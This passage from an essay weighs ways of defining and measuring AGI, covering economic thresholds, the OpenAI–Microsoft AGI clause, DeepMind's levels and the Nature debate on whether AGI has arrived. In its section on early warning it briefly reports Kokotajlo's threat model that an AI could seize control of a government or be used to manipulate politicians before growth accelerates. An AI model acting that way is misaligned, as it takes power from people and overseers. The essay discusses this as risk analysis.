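Now suppose that competition from the AI cuts the price of office work by 90% and nothing else changes. The office work is then worth $160,000 a year and the manual work is still worth $600,000, so the AI's share of the total is 21%. The AI therefore does most of the valuable work only if the work is valued at the old prices. Karnofsky avoided this problem by using the jobs and wages of 2016.

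Because wages are much higher in rich countries, an AI might be able to do more than half of the world's work, measured by wages, while still being unable to do most of the world's jobs.

Tests of paid tasks, such as GDPval, measure whether an AI system can do the work, but whether employers use it also depends on its cost. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. It could outperform people at most jobs and still replace almost nobody because it is so expensive.

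Even careful readers can accidentally change a definition. Fortune (2025) summarised OpenAI's as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". OpenAI's charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires systems to outperform people, not just match them.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

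In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. Under the unpublished agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, which is not strictly an effect, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system had that ability before it had earned the money. Profit also depends on competition, so a very capable system could earn very little if rivals offered something similar for less, and a much less capable one could earn $100 billion if customers had no alternative.

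According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI still had an incentive to declare AGI, because it would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel agreed. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply.

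On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
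| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage but with a total cap |
| Sales through other cloud companies | Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company |

Microsoft described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. The full contract isn't public, but payments with a fixed end date and a cap don't need a definition of AGI. These payments therefore no longer depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he talked about an "AGI era" that September.

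The companies had tried letting one side decide, setting a profit threshold and relying on a panel of experts, but they ended up using dates. A date gives neither side a reason to argue about whether AGI has arrived. The choice doesn't prove that AGI can't be defined precisely enough for a contract.

OpenAI has also set itself a goal it has not yet defined. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, who called AGI "not a super useful term" while the clause was still in force, wants the company to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. He and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said they would "define what that means" at that point. Until they do, nobody can bet on whether OpenAI will succeed, because it could choose the criteria for success after seeing the results.

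### What the measures showed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was spreading quickly through companies, but its measured effects were small relative to its use. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Alex Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

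A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). A test of how much code programmers write would have suggested a much larger change than users experienced.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This matters a great deal to people starting their careers, but it is far smaller than the effects of the industrial revolution. AI can also have serious effects without raising growth.

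AI research has changed faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Anthropic also has a threshold based on effects, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, which it had not announced reaching by September. If the 26% of the work that AI leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate the time spent on half the work, although it could also reach that pace by speeding up the parts that people lead.

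### Why ability may take years to change the economy

Companies have to build products, factories and routines around a new technology before it can change the economy. Kokotajlo adds that they have to compete with established firms that have already paid for their equipment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies like electricity often raise productivity only after people have invented many other things to go with them. A forecaster can therefore expect very capable AI soon and a transformed economy much later, as Barnett did when he predicted a gap of two decades between AI that passes college exams and AI that transforms human life.

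Work that still needs people can also hold growth back. Davidson imagines giving a billion laptops to the workers who would benefit most. This raises output, but once there are ten billion laptops, another billion adds little because there aren't enough people to use them. AI systems that could do any laptop job would remove this limit. But if running factories still required people, growth would depend on how much the factories could produce.

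Davidson thinks AI could overcome these limits through a feedback loop that once worked for people. For thousands of years, better ideas about farming and health allowed the population to grow, and larger populations had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. AI could restart it, because AI systems with good ideas about chips and software would make it possible to run more AI systems. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more.

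Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how large these effects will be. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with the view that world growth above 30% a year is plausible. At 30% a year, the world economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

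This disagreement is only partly about how much work AI will be able to do, so more test results can't settle all of it. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two researchers discuss what would happen once AI had automated the vast majority of human tasks. Even then, one gives explosive growth a 65% chance and the other 10% to 20%.

### Early warning or relevance

Most people care about AI's effects, but a forecast of when those effects will occur may give a date that is too late for anyone to prepare. Kokotajlo argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily happen before economic growth accelerates. A system might need less time and fewer skills to gain control of a government than to rebuild the world's factories, and it would be worth running for that purpose even at a million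 dollars a day. An AI company might also use its best system to persuade politicians that its critics were wrong about safety.

Kokotajlo compares this with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Anyone waiting for growth to rise would have noticed the change 150 years too late. He doesn't put much weight on the analogy, and he accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been almost certain by 1810, although most of it hadn't happened yet.

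Growth might still give some warning if it accelerates gradually. Paul Christiano, who also made the olympiad forecast, expects the world economy to double in four years before it first doubles in one. Growth would then average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%, which would be easy to notice. But Kokotajlo also describes a scenario in which growth jumps from 3% to 300% because companies take years to deploy each new technology while research keeps accelerating. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise think radical change could arrive without a smaller transformation first.

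Tests of ability can give earlier warning than growth figures, but they can also raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs three years to prepare and that AI passes a test four years before the economy changes. If the government starts preparing when AI passes the test, it will be ready a year early. If it waits for growth figures published a year after the change, it will be ready four years late. Now suppose that only one in five passes on such tests is followed by such a change. Preparing after every pass would still be worthwhile if it prevented all the damage and the damage cost more than five times as much as preparing.

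A government can therefore reasonably act on a test that is wrong four times out of five. The same test would be a bad way to settle a bet on transformative AI, because the wrong person would usually win, and bettors can wait for the growth figures instead.

The speed of AI research is a useful compromise for governments. It reflects AI's effect on real work, and it should change before the wider economy does if Davidson's feedback loop is right. But limits on factories and deployment could still keep a large acceleration in research from spreading to the wider economy, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly self-reported. An independent auditor could check these figures by having comparable research teams do the same projects with and without AI, and repeating the comparison every few months.

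## Whether the abilities shown so far amount to AGI

Economic growth can show that AI has changed the world, but anyone asking whether AGI exists now has to judge by what AI systems have already done. By December 2026 they had passed five-minute Turing tests, won olympiad gold medals and finished tasks that take a person about a week. Some researchers argue that no single result like these can settle whether AGI exists but that together they can, and that people should therefore define AGI by a broad set of demonstrated abilities instead of one score.

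### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine definitions, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A good definition should:

- judge what a system can do, whatever its inner workings and whether or not it is conscious
- require both generality (how many tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them)
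- include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks
- count what a system is able to do, even if nobody has deployed it
- use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to mark
- describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point

Because deployment doesn't matter, a law against AI lawyers couldn't stop a system from being AGI.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In response, Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but also require performance. They think a model that can attempt maths and programming without being reliably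 right is not yet good enough.

Their scheme places each system in a grid.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online workers doing tasks through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
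| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including maths and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". They thought Competent AGI best matched most older definitions, while OpenAI's definition was closer to Virtuoso.

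The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose one adult in 100 can translate Japanese into English. A system that matches the median translator is Competent at the task, but it translates better than 99.5% of all adults. If the list of tasks includes many specialised skills, no individual person would be Competent at most of them. Whether Competent AGI is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary person therefore depends on the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not write.

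"Levels of AGI" calls its placements approximate, and at least one seems to break the paper's own rule. The paper rates the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. With only two columns, the grid could group a system that can do 60% of cognitive tasks with one that can do 95%.

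Nobody appears to have rated the systems of late 2026 on a full set of tasks. They have clearly moved above Emerging, the level of the 2023 models, in maths. But a rating of Competent AGI requires results on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues left open how many tasks a system must pass.

### The argument in *Nature*

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made the boldest case that AI has already arrived at this point. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, conclude that by reasonable standards some AI systems are generally intelligent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

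1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. The boundary is vague, but people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't.
2. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. It is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.
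4. The best language models have shown abilities that would be more than enough to credit a person with general intelligence.
5. These models therefore have general intelligence.

According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the essay sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require the third because very few people reach it.

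They also reject several other demands, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length.

| Demand | Why Chen and colleagues reject it |
|---|---|
| A body | People would call an alien intelligent if it could communicate only by radio |
| Its own goals | An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who needed one |
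| No invented facts | People also have false memories and state them confidently |
| A picture of the physical world | A system only needs to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |

The chess comparison works for chess but not for general intelligence as the essay defines it. Learning an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon is a cognitive task that most people can do. A system that needed ten years of practice would fail that task, however well it eventually played. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by including the ability to learn new skills in their definition of AGI.

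The reply about bodies has a similar weakness. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then calls including movement anthropocentric. It would have been simpler to exclude physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do.

The comparison with false memories leaves out a practical difference. Another commenter observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are unreliable. If an AI system can't do that, its user has to check every answer, even if the system makes no more mistakes than the professor.

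The biggest gap in the argument is the step from passing certain tests to being able to do "almost all" cognitive tasks. If a stranger wins an olympiad medal, you can safely assume she can remember yesterday's conversation. You can't assume the same of machines such as GPT-5, which was excellent at maths but couldn't store new memories. A tester who asks for more evidence from a machine than from a person is therefore holding both to the same standard.

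### Competence under novelty

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on tasks, even across many subjects, isn't enough for general intelligence, which also requires coping with new situations, uncertainty and changing goals.

Their best evidence is an experiment by Loru and colleagues, who asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when told about the uncertainty. A test that recorded only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

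Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that can diagnose a patient without the crucial test result is probably relying on some pattern in the questions, and a hospital can't count on that pattern to hold for its own patients.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. The estimate is a forecast, not a measurement, and slow adoption could explain why few firms report returns.

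The experiments also used models older than those of late 2026, which have done well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Those results weaken the claim that AI can't handle novelty, but don't refute it. Chen and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to the reply. Their essay suggests they might ask how well ordinary people cope with the same changes.

### Whether many tests are better than one

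Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) later updated their paper, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, to respond to the *Nature* essay. They argue that each tier of evidence counts towards general intelligence only if its tests measure what people think they measure. They doubt that a Turing test, an olympiad and a PhD-level exam all measure the same thing.

Passing several tests is also only slightly better evidence of AGI than passing one if the same cause, such as training on similar questions, could explain every pass. A two-hour conversation with an expert, a new game and a month of office work would together be a better test than three written exams.

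Subasioglu and Subasioglu add, much as Chollet did, that a test score reflects both what a system can learn and what it has already encountered. An adult who knows nothing about a subject she never studied isn't necessarily unintelligent, and a model may likewise fail a test only because its training data left out the subject. They consider this a flaw in every test of current performance, but testers can reduce it by teaching the system and a group of people something newly invented and then testing both.

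They also cite low single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that success on its predecessor had not carried over, but the best ARC-AGI-2 score has since passed 90%.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In his comment on Daily Nous, he imagines a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also compares judging an AI to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is usually enough, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

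The table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it could never exist. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10^148 possible messages of just 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can answer new questions well, but that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

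### What would change each side's mind

Marcus has said that success at eight of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage would change his view. This is in tension with his joint reply to the essay, which says that similar behaviour alone reveals nothing about whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. If that were strictly true, no list of tasks could persuade him.

Maudlin told another commenter that no output alone would be enough for him and that he would need to know how the system produced it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu likewise want to examine a system's design, for example to see whether it can revise what it knows without retraining.

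Under their own definition, Chen and colleagues should change their minds if shown a long list of ordinary cognitive tasks that people can do and the best models can't. A few failures would not be enough, because the definition only requires success at "almost all" tasks.

Testers could give people and an AI the same set of problems, then change the conditions and test them again. Suppose people's scores fall from 80% to 75%. If the AI's score falls from 95% to 40%, its earlier success was fragile, which would seriously weaken the *Nature* essay's case. If it falls only to 92%, the reply loses its main evidence. If it falls to 75%, Chen and colleagues could say that the AI still matches people, while their critics could say that it lost four times as many points. The two sides would then agree on the results and disagree only about whether to call the AI's ability AGI.

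Part of the present dispute is about how to define AGI. Nobody claims that language models have bodies or learn from as few examples as children do, but people disagree about whether AGI requires these things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, one of which requires AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could easily meet the *Nature* essay's definition and fall far short of that one.

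*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, criticizes it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the question is the bigger problem. The slip matters because a ten-year-old has general intelligence in the ordinary sense but could not do most of what people expect from AGI. In the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter compared "intelligence" to "game", a word people use without trouble until they meet something unfamiliar. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, we could argue forever about whether it was a game, even though we all knew exactly what they were doing.

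How well AI copes with novelty is still a question of evidence, though, and changing the vocabulary won't answer it.

### Changing the standard after a pass

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing their tests once AI passes them. Comparing Marcus' two lists of tasks is a rough way to check this. In 2022 he proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. His 2024 bet with Brundage kept all of these except the cooking and added six more.

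The new list is easier because it doesn't require a robot, but harder because some of the added tasks require prize-winning work. Marcus and Brundage agreed on it three years before their deadline, however, and it replaced a list that AI had not completed. Changing a standard in advance gives both sides a chance to object, whereas one side could avoid ever losing if it could change the standard after a pass.

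People can also lower the standard. A definition from the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. Chen and colleagues drop the autonomy requirement, which they admit current models don't meet. They may be right that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, but dropping a requirement because AI fails it is no different from adding one because AI passed the others.

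Testers also have good reasons to add tasks. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding, because nobody can list every task in advance and developers can train for a fixed list. For example, Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like students than like judges, because the models learn from written decisions and judges often have reasons they don't write down. Few people would have thought to test for this before models did well on law exams.

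Adding tasks becomes unfair when one failure is enough to reject a system. If a system can do 95% of the tasks that people typically can, and critics test it on 100 new ones chosen at random, it has less than a 1% chance of doing them all but about a 99% chance of doing at least 90. Requiring a perfect score would also reject nearly every person.

Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a system can fail some tasks and still count as AGI. They say testers can show that a system is not AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They also expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, which would allow some failures.

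### The case for a single score

A list of demonstrated abilities is more informative than an average score, which hides individual strengths and weaknesses. From the list, an employer can see whether a system remembers instructions from last week, and a government can see whether it is good at chemistry before it is good at ethics, a combination that Morris and colleagues think could be dangerous.

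But a score is much better for forecasting. Anyone can calculate how far GPT-4's MMLU score was from Jacob Steinhardt's prediction. If he had predicted "Competent AGI" instead, people could still be arguing about whether he was right. With scores from several years, a forecaster can also fit a trend and see when new scores depart from it.

Scores also make it possible to compare systems. Suppose two systems can both plan experiments, but only one can translate novels and only the other can design buildings. Neither is better on every task, so ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give translation and architecture. With a scoring rule, people make that decision before they know which system it will favour.

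An exact threshold set in advance is also the best protection against reinterpretation. Chen and colleagues rightly say that any such threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary too, but people accept it because it is the same for everyone and nobody can change it on election day. Many scores in this field measure the wrong thing, but critics can at least identify the error and estimate its size. It is harder to find the error in a judgement that "the evidence" is now sufficient.

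A list can have the same advantage if it comes with a pass mark. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, the pass mark is eight out of ten tasks. Each task is a demonstrated ability that a panel has to judge, but the number of successes then settles who won, and people can see from the list which tasks those were.

A test can set a pass mark without fixing the tasks in advance. A forecasting question could require a system to do at least 90 of 100 new cognitive tasks that an independent panel writes after the system's release. Each task would be one that most adults can do, though some would first require a week of training.
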